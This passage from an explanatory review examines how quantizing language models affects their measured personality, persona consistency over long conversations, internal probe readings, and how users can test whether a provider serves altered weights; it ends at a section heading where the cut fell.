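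After averaging over the four versions of each question, their smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored exactly as a model would if it ignored the content of the statements, on both scales and in every condition. The smallest models in *Precision Shapes Personality* may also ignore the content, although TRAIT's questions are more concrete and models with fewer than a billion weights may handle them better. If they do ignore it, the shifts under NF4 would be changes in a preference for certain letters or positions rather than in extraversion.

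In *Precision Shapes Personality*, NF4 had a larger effect than the other levels of precision. In Debevc and colleagues' experiment, quantization had a smaller effect than changes of language and wording. These findings could both be true of the same model if going from 16 bits to 4 changed its answers more than going from 16 to 8, but less than rephrasing the instructions did.

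## Quantized models told to play a personality

Developers who want a chatbot with a particular personality usually describe it in the prompt. They care less about the model's default answers than about whether a quantized copy adopts the assigned personality and keeps it throughout a conversation.

### Sixteen assigned types

After the default questionnaire, Fu and colleagues gave each of their 24 model versions the same 60 statements 16 more times, assigning a different MBTI type each time. They told the model that it was a human of that type and described the type's strengths, weaknesses, typical careers, relationships and reactions to stress. They repeated this description before every statement, so the model did not need to retain it from one statement to the next.

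Some personality descriptions nearly answer the questionnaire's statements. An ISTJ, for example, is described as enjoying making everything orderly and organized, and one statement is about liking schedules and lists. To score as an ISTJ, a model mostly has to understand the description and apply it.

Fu and colleagues checked whether each result matched the type assigned in the prompt, and whether each quantized copy's result matched the original model's under the same prompt. A copy can pass one check and fail the other. When the prompt assigned ISTJ, the original Llama 3.1 8B came out as INTJ and both 4-bit copies as ISTJ, so those copies matched the prompt but not the original. When the prompt assigned ESFJ, the original and all three copies came out as ENFJ, so the copies matched the original, but all four results differed from the assigned type by one letter.

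The first table shows how many of the 16 prompts each version followed in all four letters.

| Model | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The second shows under how many of the 16 prompts a copy's type departed from the original's.

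| Model | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14 | 14 | 5 |

In the four models with up to 24 billion weights, 4-bit quantization made little difference. The eight 4-bit copies differed from their originals in 18 of 128 comparisons. In 4 of these, the copy followed a prompt that the original had not; in 6, it did not follow one that the original had; and in 8, both were wrong in different ways. The copies followed 76 of 128 prompts, compared with 78 at the originals' rate.

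The 2-bit copies of the same four models followed 8 of 64 prompts, compared with 39 for the originals. The copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B came out as ENFJ every time. The copy of Mistral Small came out as ENFJ 12 times and as ESFJ or ESTJ the other times. The Mistral 7B copy departed from its original on 13 prompts instead of 15 only because the original also came out as ENFJ on three of them.

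The two Llama models were the exceptions at 2 bits. The smaller model still produced seven different types, and the larger one followed 12 prompts. As with the default types, either AQLM or the model family could explain the difference.

### Which letters resisted the prompt

According to Fu and colleagues, extraversion and intuition resist the prompt, and feeling and judging show a similar tendency. Their tables can be used to count how often the four smaller original models got each letter wrong. Each letter appears in eight of the 16 types, so the four models had 32 chances in total to get it wrong.

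| Assigned letter | Times the result had the opposite letter |
|---|---|
| S (became N) | 12 of 32 |
| P (became J) | 9 of 32 |
| I (became E) | 4 of 32 |
| T (became F) | 1 of 32 |
| N (became S) | 1 of 32 |
| E, F or J | never |

Of the 27 wrong letters, 26 matched ENFJ. This supports the claim for intuition and judging, and less strongly for extraversion. There is little support for feeling, because models told to be thinking types nearly always came out as thinking types.

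A tendency to agree would also push results towards ENFJ. But according to the previous section's calculation, it should affect the thinking and feeling letters most, and those had the fewest errors. Agreement alone is therefore a poor explanation for these four originals, unless the descriptions of thinking types were unusually effective.

### The two large originals

The 16-bit versions of the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, came out as ENFJ under all 16 prompts, even when the prompt described an ISTP, the opposite type. Their 4-bit copies followed most of the prompts.

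Fu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. They say large models keep their own personality whatever the prompt says, and quantization weakens this resistance. Yet the 2-bit copies of smaller models also came out as ENFJ regardless of the prompt, and Fu and colleagues described that as a failure to follow instructions. Interpreting the same 16 results as a strength in one model and damage in another requires further evidence, such as the individual answers.

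The large originals' results have at least three possible explanations. The models may have a disposition too strong for the prompts to override. They may have given nearly the same answer to every statement, which produces an ENFJ result whatever the degree of agreement. Or the personality description may never have reached them, for instance because of an error in the code that assembled the prompts. Both models would then have scored as ENFJ each time, because that is their default result.

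The 60 answers behind each type would distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Answers to different statements | Answers under different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong disposition | Vary with the content | Shift towards the assigned type, but not far enough to change a letter |
| Constant answer | Nearly all the same, even to opposite statements | Nearly all the same |
| Description missing | Vary with the content | Identical, apart from the noise floor |

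The probabilities of the seven options would be even more informative, because a description that reaches the model should change them at least slightly. Researchers could also rerun the two original models and the 4-bit copies with the same code, save the exact text each model receives, and ask each one which personality it has.

A strong disposition is the hardest of the three explanations to reconcile with the other evidence. If a disposition could override 15 different personality descriptions, the model's answers should win by wide margins, and 4-bit quantization rarely flips such answers. Quantization would have had to flip enough of them to reverse three of the four letters under the ISTJ prompt.

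The copies of Llama 3.1 70B also agree closely with each other. The GPTQ and AWQ copies came out as the same type under all 16 prompts and made the same four mistakes, such as ESTJ when the prompt assigned ENTJ. The 2-bit copy matched them under 14 prompts. The three methods make different rounding errors, so the simplest explanation is that all three copies stayed close to an original that can follow such prompts. The two 4-bit copies of Qwen 2.5 72B agreed under 15 prompts.

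Other studies also make a strong disposition less likely. In *MindShift*, the questionnaire scores of large Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models almost always moved in the prompted direction. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) reports that 4-bit models with 14 and 32 billion weights kept the content of their answers and changed mainly in style, for example by using 19 and 12 percent more dashes. Only the 8-billion-weight model wrote less varied content. A nearly complete change of assigned personality at 70 billion weights would not fit this pattern.

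A fault in how the two originals were run is therefore more likely than an effect of quantization, though only a rerun could confirm it. If there was a fault, the 14 and 15 departures at 4 bits are not evidence about quantization. The claim that large models resist assigned personalities would also be unsupported, because it rests on these two originals.

The second measure can be misleading when the original's results are in doubt. The 2-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 72B followed only two of the 16 prompts, coming out as ENFJ under 11 and ENTJ under the other 5, while its 4-bit counterparts followed 9 and 10. Yet the 2-bit copy seems the most faithful of the three by the second measure, with only 5 departures.

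### What the standard errors leave out

Fu and colleagues report a standard error with each count. If p is the share of prompts with a departure, the error is

√(p × (1 − p) / 16)

For 15 departures out of 16, the share p is 0.938 and its standard error is 0.061. The GPTQ copy of Mistral Small had no departures, so its p is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of exactly 0, which implies more certainty than 16 results can justify.

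There are only 16 types and the experiment used all of them, but the formula treats the 16 prompts as a random sample from a larger set. At most, the error could indicate how the result might vary with other descriptions of the types. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which is wrong for a copy that comes out as ENFJ whatever the prompt, because its 16 results amount to one observation.

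The standard errors do not include variation between quantized copies, because the study used only one copy of each model per method. A second GPTQ copy of Qwen 2.5 14B, made with different calibration data, would have different rounding errors and might differ from the original model under none of the prompts, or under five. Such differences can be large, as in Masud and Shefa's experiment with shuffled rounding errors. To measure this variation, researchers would have to make several copies of one model with the same method, run all 16 prompts on each and compare the counts.

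### Twenty turns of storytelling

The character description usually appears once, at the start of a conversation, and every reply puts more text between it and the model's next answer. *Investigating the Personality Consistency in Quantized Role-Playing Dialogue Agents* (Wang, Fashandi and Ferreira, 2024) tested whether the assigned personality lasts as the conversation gets longer. The study used four models small enough to run on a user's own device: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each ran at 16 bits, in the 8-bit format Q8_0 and in the 4-bit format Q4_0.

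The prompt set each Big Five trait to one of two extremes, such as "introverted" or "extroverted". This gives 2⁵ = 32 personalities, which form 16 pairs of complete opposites. Two instances of the same model played each pair. Both first wrote a personal story without naming their traits. In each of the next 20 turns, they read each other's latest story and had to collaborate on a new one. With 15 repeats, this comes to 240 conversations for each model at each precision.

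At every turn, both characters also rated themselves on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. Wang and colleagues analysed the stories with one program that counts words in psychological categories and another that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then tested how accurately a simple statistical model could use the output of these programs to tell which of the two personalities had written a story.

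The two characters' stories were easy to tell apart before the conversation began but became harder to distinguish as it went on. By turn 20, their self-ratings had moved towards each other.

The change in the stories is hard to interpret because the characters were working on a joint story, so their texts would grow more alike in plot and subject even if both stayed in character. The self-ratings are better evidence of drift because the questionnaire items are about the character, not the story. But each character had just read several stories by its opposite and may have imitated them. Pairing a character with a neutral partner would separate imitation from a general weakening of the assigned personality.

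### The Think2 reminder

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Think2, requires no training. At every turn, it adds one sentence to the storytelling task, instructing the model to "think twice what is your personality" before it writes. The sentence does not repeat the traits, so the model still has to find them in the original prompt.

With the reminder, Gemma 2 9B's paired characters still rated themselves differently at turn 20, and their stories remained easy to tell apart. The reminder also helped Llama 3 8B, especially at 16 and 8 bits. Mistral 7B improved only slightly, and Gemma 7B did poorly with or without the reminder. Wang and colleagues recommend Gemma 2 9B for 4-bit use and Llama 3 8B for 8-bit use, both with Think2.

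### Whether quantization always weakens a role

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the characters' initial questionnaire scores correlated with features of their later stories. Without the reminder, the correlation fell significantly in Llama 3 8B at 16 bits and 4 bits, but much less at 8 bits. The 8-bit copy was therefore steadier than the original, which contradicts their conclusion that quantization "invariably" reduces personality consistency. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation fell significantly at all three levels of precision.

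Because the 16-bit models drift too, the effect of quantization should be measured as the difference between the quantized copy's decline and the original's. Suppose the statistical model correctly identifies the author of a story 95 percent of the time at the start for both versions. By turn 20, this falls to 70 percent for the original and 66 percent for the copy. The copy has lost 29 points, only 4 more than the original. Wang and colleagues show the curves for each version but do not calculate this difference or test whether it exceeds the variation between repeats.

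They also rescale the correlations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which can make a small change look large. If the correlations range from 0.40 to 0.50, a fall from the highest to the lowest appears as a fall from 1 to 0, just as it would if they ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. The curves can therefore show that a correlation declined, but not whether the decline was large enough for a user to notice.

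The study is good evidence that small models drift from an assigned personality during this task, and that a reminder helps some of them. It is much weaker evidence that quantization causes the drift. The results may not apply to models quantized with GPTQ or AWQ, which the study did not test.

### Drift in newer and larger models

Large models drift too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tested conversations of up to 15 turns, models moved furthest from their default assistant character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. A result from storytelling may therefore underestimate drift in a chatbot that gives emotional support.

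*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek played the friend, who had no opposing personality. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. After every four turns, four models that had not seen the student's description rated the symptoms in the latest passage on a scale from 0 to 54.

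Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the symptoms had largely disappeared by the end. Imitation of an opposite character cannot explain this, because the friend was neutral. Leins and colleagues compared three ways of slowing the decline:

| Text added during the conversation | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
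| Short reminder to stay in character | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description of the character again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had faded | 87% | 18.9 |

The short reminder resembles Think2 but had a much smaller effect than Think2 did on Gemma 2 9B. One possible reason is that Think2 appeared before every story, whereas Leins and colleagues added their reminder at most five times, and each one applied only to the next reply. On the fixed schedule, the rating fell by an average of 4.8 points over passages without a reminder and 0.6 over passages with one. Part of this gap comes from the steep decline at the start, before any reminders. The gap still suggests that a reminder's effect fades quickly, and Wang and colleagues only measured stories written immediately after one.

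The figure of 87 percent covers only the period after the first interventions. Over the whole conversation, the median decline was 6.9 points with the specific instructions and 21.0 without any, a reduction of about two thirds. A model received the ratings on each of the 18 symptoms and wrote these instructions to return the ratings to their starting values. The same ratings determined the result, so the method may improve the score more than it improves the role-play.

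Repeated testing can affect a conversation, because a questionnaire left in the model's context may reinforce its assigned role. *SPASM* (2026) avoids this by sending its test questions to the same model in a separate request, along with the character description and the conversation so far, so the questions and answers never enter the conversation. The same procedure would allow a fair comparison of drift in an original model and its quantized copy.

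Unlike these newer experiments, *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares levels of precision, using 1,785 multi-turn role-play dialogues. The researchers tested six models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 70B, as 4-bit copies made with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. They also tested pruned copies, in which half the weights were set to zero.

Over all the compressed copies, consistency across turns averaged 89 percent of the original's score, but the pruned copies alone averaged 77 percent. If each model had three quantized copies and two pruned ones, the quantized copies must have averaged about

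(5 × 89 − 2 × 77) / 3 = 97 percent

The same calculation gives 96 percent for variety of expression and 99 percent for speaking in character. These losses are small, and Ning and colleagues likewise find that quantization preserves role-play better than pruning. However, the averages combine six models and three methods, so a large loss in one quantized copy could go unnoticed. A single consistency score cannot show whether a quantized copy starts out slightly worse than its original or loses its assigned personality faster as the conversation continues.

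## Measurements inside quantized models

A language model computes its answer through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32, each of which takes in a long list of numbers, called the internal state, and outputs a revised version. Anyone with the weights can record the state after any layer. Researchers use these recordings to look for changes that don't show in the final answer, such as a preference that has weakened but still determines it. They also use them to try to measure traits without asking the model to describe itself.

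### Entropy and the option gap

While each model filled in the MBTI-style questionnaire, Fu and colleagues computed scores for the letters A to G at every layer, not only the last. Softmax turns a layer's seven scores into probabilities, and two numbers then express how strongly that layer favours one option. The first is the entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

added up over the seven options. It is zero if one option has all the probability and highest if all seven are equal. The second is the option gap, the highest probability minus the second highest. It resembles the answer margin, but compares probabilities instead of scores.

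| Invented distribution | Entropy | Option gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: one seventh for each option | 1.95 | 0 |
| Peaked: 94% for one option, 1% for each of the others | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Near tie: 48% and 47%, 1% for each of the others | 0.94 | 0.01 |

For the flat distribution, the entropy is 7 × (1/7) × ln 7 = 1.95. For the peaked one, it is 0.94 × 0.062 + 6 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.33. In the last row, the model gives five options very little probability and splits the rest about evenly between the other two. Its entropy is only half the maximum, yet a tiny disturbance could flip the answer, so the gap identifies fragile answers better than entropy does.

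Fu and colleagues average both numbers over the 60 statements, which hides how either number varies between statements. An average gap of 0.5 could mean a gap of 0.5 on every statement, or a gap of 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Quantization would flip few answers in the first case and perhaps many in the second.

### When the options separate

In Llama 3.1 8B, the seven options stay close together until about layer 21. Over layers 22 to 32, entropy falls and the gap widens until one option clearly leads. This happens smoothly and in much the same way in the original and the 4-bit copies, but late or unsteadily in the 2-bit copy. Fu and colleagues report similar curves for the other five models.

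Fu and colleagues also compared two assigned personalities in Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the model it was an ENFJ, its default type, lowered the entropy and widened the gap in the later layers. Telling it it was an ISTP, the opposite type, did the reverse. They infer that a prompt in line with the model's own personality reinforces its decisions. A tendency to agree could also contribute to this pattern. As counted in the section on questionnaires, an ENFJ should agree with 29 of the 49 statements that affect the type and an ISTP with only 20, so answering as an ENFJ would be easier for a model that leans towards "Agree".

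The curves for the early layers are hard to interpret. Training optimizes only the model's final output, so an earlier layer need not store a preference in a form that the final scoring step can use. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and the final step adds the first to the score for A, subtracts it from the score for B, and ignores the second. If the state at layer 10 is (0, 3), both options score 0 and appear tied, even though the second number already holds the information that will decide the answer. If a later layer then copies the second number into the first, the state becomes (3, 3), and the probability of A rises to 99.8 percent.

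High entropy in the early layers could therefore mean that the network has not yet reached an answer, or that it has not yet turned its answer into a letter. Fu and colleagues choose the first reading and compare it to the way people gradually form a view of themselves. Testing the models on easy factual questions with lettered options would help to distinguish the two. If entropy also stayed high until about layer 21 on those questions, the curves would reflect when Llama produces letters rather than anything specific to personality.

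Looking at only seven letters can also mislead, because an early layer might give nearly all its probability to other words, and the small remainder would still look like a distribution of opinion over the questionnaire's options. The last layer doesn't have these problems, since its scores determine the answer. The gaps between the options' scores at that layer for each statement would be more useful than the rest of the curve for comparing an original model with its quantized copy.

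### A decoding rule that amplifies an earlier layer

Fu and colleagues also tested whether interference with the last step could change a model's type. For each answer, their rule finds the intermediate layer whose seven probabilities differ most from the final layer's. It then scores every option as

log p(final) + k × log p(intermediate)

and picks the highest. They set k to 5, 10 and so on up to 40. The rule adapts an existing method named DoLa, which contrasts layers to make models more factual. DoLa subtracts the earlier layer's contribution, whereas this rule adds it and multiplies it.

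Even at k = 5, the intermediate layer has five sixths of the say, and at k = 40 it has almost 98 percent. With only two options, suppose the final layer gives A 90 percent and B 10 percent, while the intermediate layer leans slightly the other way, at 45 and 55:

| k | Combined probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | A |
| 5 | 77% | A |
| 10 | 55% | A |
| 15 | 31% | B |

A slight preference, close to 50–50, overrides a nine-to-one preference. The slight preference comes from a layer the rule selected for its disagreement with the final layer, and may have nothing to do with the statement.

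As k rose, the original Llama 3.1 8B changed personality type several times by default but remained an ENFJ when the prompt assigned that type. The GPTQ copy changed type earlier and more often. The AWQ copy was fairly stable by default but less stable at high k when the prompt assigned a personality. Mistral 7B hardly changed. Among the 2-bit copies, both Llama models were unexpectedly stable and both Qwen models were highly sensitive, a difference that again coincides with the split between AQLM and AutoRound.

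These results come from a stress test, since no one runs a chatbot with this rule. Fu and colleagues also tried no value of k between 0 and 5, where the final layer could still have more influence than the intermediate one. Stability under the rule isn't necessarily a good sign. An intermediate layer that gives every option the same probability adds the same amount to each and doesn't change the result, and one that favours the letter A for every statement pushes the result towards ENFJ. Fu and colleagues note that their probability measures have no causal interpretation.

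### A preregistered project on distress and leaving

In August 2026, an independent researcher began posting a series of experiments on LessWrong, an online forum with many posts on AI safety. The experiments test whether quantization changes what the project calls welfare-relevant indicators, such as expressions of distress or attempts to leave a conversation. The project takes no position on whether models have experiences. It measures both behaviour and internal states in the same quantized copies. The researcher published the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to single out whichever measure happened to change.

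The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has about 4 billion weights. The author made copies at 8, 4 and 3 bits by plain rounding. The 3-bit copy largely broke down, with a perplexity of 511 compared with 18 for the original, so the main conclusions are based on the other two copies.

The first study tested whether quantization flips individual outcomes, shifts average behaviour in either direction, has larger effects at fewer bits, and makes repeated runs vary more. In one test, the model had a tool for ending the conversation and went through 154 scenarios ten times each. The main measure was how often it ended the conversation out of refusal or aversion. That rate changed by about 1 percentage point at 8 bits and by less at 4 bits. The test was designed to detect changes of about 13 points, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

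Results for individual scenarios changed much more. In 32 percent of scenarios, the 4-bit copy and the original differed on whether they left in most of their ten runs, while sampling alone would produce a difference in about 13 percent. At 8 bits, the difference was no larger than sampling would produce. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern for social bias.

In a second test, a simulated user rejected the model's work six times in a row, and a larger model rated the frustration in the smaller model's replies from 0 to 10. The rating rose by 0.9 at 4 bits. The author calls this suggestive because it was a secondary measure with little statistical power. Another small model, SmolLM3, served as a check on the procedure. The rate at which it left conversations rose by 6 points after plain rounding to 4 bits but did not detectably change with AWQ at 4 bits.

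### Linear probes

*Study 2 registration exploring representational counterparts*, the plan for the project's second study, moves from behaviour to internal states. Its main instrument is the linear probe, a small formula that researchers fit to recorded states in order to predict a label. The probe multiplies each number in the state by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total t into a probability:

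probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

For a state of (2, −1), coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, t is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 82 percent. A probe learns its coefficients for one particular layer, so the layer does not have to store information in the form that the final step uses. This avoids the problem with Fu and colleagues' early readings.

The author trained three probes on the 16-bit original's states at layer 18 and then left them unchanged. The exit probe was trained to predict whether the model would end the conversation, based on its earlier turns. The distress probe was trained to distinguish conversations with high frustration ratings from those with low ones. The third probe, a control, was trained to identify the conversation's type of task.

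Every copy then processed the same conversations, written by the original model, so any difference had to come from the weights. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Probe | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
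| Distress | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Task (control) | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

The probes did not show the predicted loss of accuracy. At 8 and 4 bits, the exit probe's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and the distress probe's changed by at most 1 point relative to the control. None of these changes was statistically significant. The smallest loss the study could have detected ranged from 1 to 5 points, depending on the comparison.

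At 3 bits, the exit probe's accuracy fell by 15 points, although the value in the table fell by only 0.05. This happens when all the states shift together. If conversations that end in an exit score 2 and the others score −2, a cut-off at 0 separates them. Adding 3 to every score gives 5 and 1. The exits still score higher, but the probe now labels every conversation as an exit because both scores are above 0.

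The null result at 4 bits is good evidence that rounding left the distinctions intact at that layer, but much weaker evidence about what the copy will do. The copies wrote nothing in this test, and a probe that only detects angry or apologetic wording will keep working as long as the copy can read. Rounding also affects the layers between the probe and the output, and where two options are nearly tied, a shift too small to affect the probe's results can still change the choice. The exit probe read the 4-bit copy's states almost perfectly, yet that same copy had reached a different outcome from the original's in nearly a third of the scenarios.

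### Persona directions

A probe's coefficients define a direction in the space of possible states, but researchers can find a trait's direction more simply. They prompt a model to show the trait, prompt it to show the opposite, average the internal states over each set of replies and subtract one average from the other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does this for 53 traits and credits the method to Rimsky and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Chen and colleagues call the result a persona vector. To measure the trait in a new reply, researchers project the reply's internal state onto the direction, which means calculating how far along the direction the state lies.

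*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to the Big Five. It builds each trait's direction from prompts that call for more or less of the trait, then estimates a score from 0 to 100 from the model's internal state under a neutral prompt. The score does not depend on which letter the model picks on a questionnaire. But the researchers choose the prompts, so the extraversion direction reflects their idea of extraversion, and whether it predicts behaviour has to be tested separately.

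*The Assistant Axis* starts from characters instead of traits. The researchers collected up to 1,200 replies for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, from each of three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. The axis runs from a model's average state when fully playing a role to its average state as the default assistant. A model's position on the axis predicted when it would slip out of its usual character. The researchers also steered the models, which means shifting their states along the axis as they wrote. Steering them away from the assistant end made them take on other identities more readily. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the states directly.

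The LessWrong project extracted two such directions, a distress direction and an assistant axis, from the original Qwen model. It then measured the quantized copies' average position along each direction relative to the original's, first on replies that each copy wrote itself and then on identical text.

| Direction | 8 bits, own replies | 4 bits, own replies | 4 bits, identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
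| Distress | −0.08 | +0.53 | +0.14 |
| Assistant axis (negative is away from the assistant) | +0.13 | −0.80 | −0.25 |

At 4 bits, both shifts on the copy's own replies were statistically significant. The author also measured shifts along 32 random directions, because rounding moves the states somewhat along any direction. On identical text, the largest random shift was 0.18, so the distress shift of 0.14 was within the random range, while the shift along the assistant axis was somewhat larger than expected by chance. Most of the movement appeared only when the copy wrote its own replies, plausibly because small differences build up as it continues its own text.

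The frustration ratings of the same conversations rose by 1.4 points at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy's replies were also longer and more repetitive, and after the author adjusted for that, the remaining 0.6-point rise could have been chance. The higher ratings may reflect more frustration or only longer replies. The author had also predicted that either internal states or behaviour would change while the other stayed the same, and that repeated runs would vary more at low precision. Neither happened at 8 or 4 bits.

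The distress direction shows that a direction's name can misdescribe what it measures. It put conversations constructed to show increasing frustration in nearly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.95, but its correlation with rated frustration in the model's natural replies was about −0.05. It did correlate at 0.51 with the higher of frustration and self-deprecation, so the author treats it as a measure of general negative feeling. A direction labelled "agreeableness" could similarly pass a test on made-up examples but track politeness or something else in real conversations.

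Reading a trait from a direction doesn't establish that the direction drives behaviour, so Walsh and Barkett (2026) test the two separately in *Representation Without Control*, a study of risk-taking. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, probes could read a model's preferences between tasks even when a prompt gave it a new persona, but steering along the same directions only weakly affected its choices. The LessWrong project seems to have had the same difficulty. According to the title of what appears to be its third study, given in a comment on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, steering moved the internal states but had no detectable effect on behaviour.

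The project tested directions in one small model quantized by plain rounding, not GPTQ, AWQ or AQLM, and none of the directions represents a Big Five trait. The same method would also work for those quantizers and traits. For example, researchers could extract an agreeableness direction from an original model, confirm that it predicts how that model treats people, and compare the original with a GPTQ copy on identical text and on replies each model writes.

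## Quantized models in public services and how to check them

Researchers need a model's weights to take measurements inside it, but most people who use language models don't have the weights. They send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company, or provider, decides how many bits to store each weight in and may not tell its customers.

### How common low-bit serving is

Storing weights in fewer bits saves providers time and memory. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reviews public measurements of models with 9 to 20 billion weights. On a server that handles few requests at once, 4-bit weights cut the time per token by a quarter to a half. They also shrink a model with 14 billion weights from about 28 gigabytes to about 10. Scores fall by about one point on MMLU and up to four on GSM8K.

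The clearest public evidence of the precision providers use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many providers. Its precision labels range from int4 to fp32, plus "unknown", and customers can restrict their requests to the labels they choose. *Think Fast* (2026) gives the label for each open model it tested through OpenRouter. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B ran at 16 bits, several Qwen 3 models and DeepSeek V3 at 8, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 at 4.

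The list covers only one study's preferred providers, so it is weak evidence about the whole market. It does show that 8-bit serving was common in 2026 and that some of the largest open models ran at 4 bits. The providers supplied the labels themselves, and *Think Fast* accepted services labelled "unknown" on the assumption that any provider using fewer than 8 bits would say so.

### Models trained for 4-bit weights

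Some developers now train their models to work with 4-bit weights before releasing them. The main examples are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. The experts hold most of the weights, so developers can get most of the memory savings by quantizing only those.

OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), their expert weights take 4.25 bits each in the MXFP4 format, and OpenAI used this format during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The larger model has 117 billion weights and takes up about 65 gigabytes, compared with about 234 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

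Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card describes the same approach, with 4-bit integers, for a reasoning model with a trillion weights. Moonshot AI says it used this approach because reasoning models write very long replies and quantizing them after training often makes them perform much worse. It calls the resulting speed-up lossless but reports benchmark results only for the 4-bit model, so readers can't check this claim against a 16-bit version.

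vLLM lists the later Kimi K2.6 and K2.7-Code as 4-bit integer models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion weights, uses MXFP4 and trains with quantization from the start of post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes 4-bit training of the expert weights, and *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash among the models released with quantized weights. These models use 4 bits for only some of their weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking keep their attention layers and output layer at higher precision. A single label can't describe such a mixture, which may be why the provider of DeepSeek V4 Flash in *Think Fast* reported 8 bits.

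A model of this kind may have no 16-bit original to compare it with. During DeepSeek's training, the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights. At each step, it rounds them to 4 bits, computes the model's output from the rounded weights and applies the correction to the master copy. The master copy isn't a fair comparison, because training never optimized the model to run on it directly. A version from before the 4-bit training isn't one either, because it has also had less training of other kinds.

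Users sometimes ask for 16-bit originals that aren't available. On Hugging Face, for example, someone asked when a 16-bit version of Kimi K3 would appear, and others replied that there wasn't one. Moonshot AI explains how to convert Kimi K2 Thinking to 16 bits, but this only unpacks the 4-bit weights. The converted model takes up more space but contains the same rounded values.

Researchers can't isolate any effect of 4-bit weights on these models' personality scores, but they can still test whether a further compressed copy or a provider's service behaves differently from the released model.

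### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method for comparing a service with published weights using only the text that each produces. It works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. For one test, Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from the service, and ten from the published weights on your own hardware, with the same sampling settings.
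3. Compare the replies to each prompt in pairs. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same character.
4. Compute the average similarity within the reference replies, add the average within the service's replies, and subtract twice the average between the two groups. This estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recompute the distance each time. The share of shuffles that give at least the observed distance is the p-value.

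A tiny invented case shows why the shuffling is necessary. Suppose there is one prompt, and the similarity is 1 if two replies are the same word and 0 otherwise. The reference answers "yes" three times and "no" once, while the service answers "yes" once and "no" three times. Half of the pairs within each group match, and 6 of the 16 pairs between the groups do. The distance is

0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

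There are 70 ways to divide these eight replies into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a distance of at least 0.25. The p-value is 34 / 70 = 0.49, so the difference could easily be chance. If all four reference replies had been "yes" and all four service replies "no", only 2 of the 70 divisions would give a distance that large, and the p-value would be 0.03.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine providers. Each service offered one of four Llama models, and failed only if its output differed from that of the reference weights at both 32 and 16 bits. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of the reference weights as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

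### Why a difference does not prove quantization

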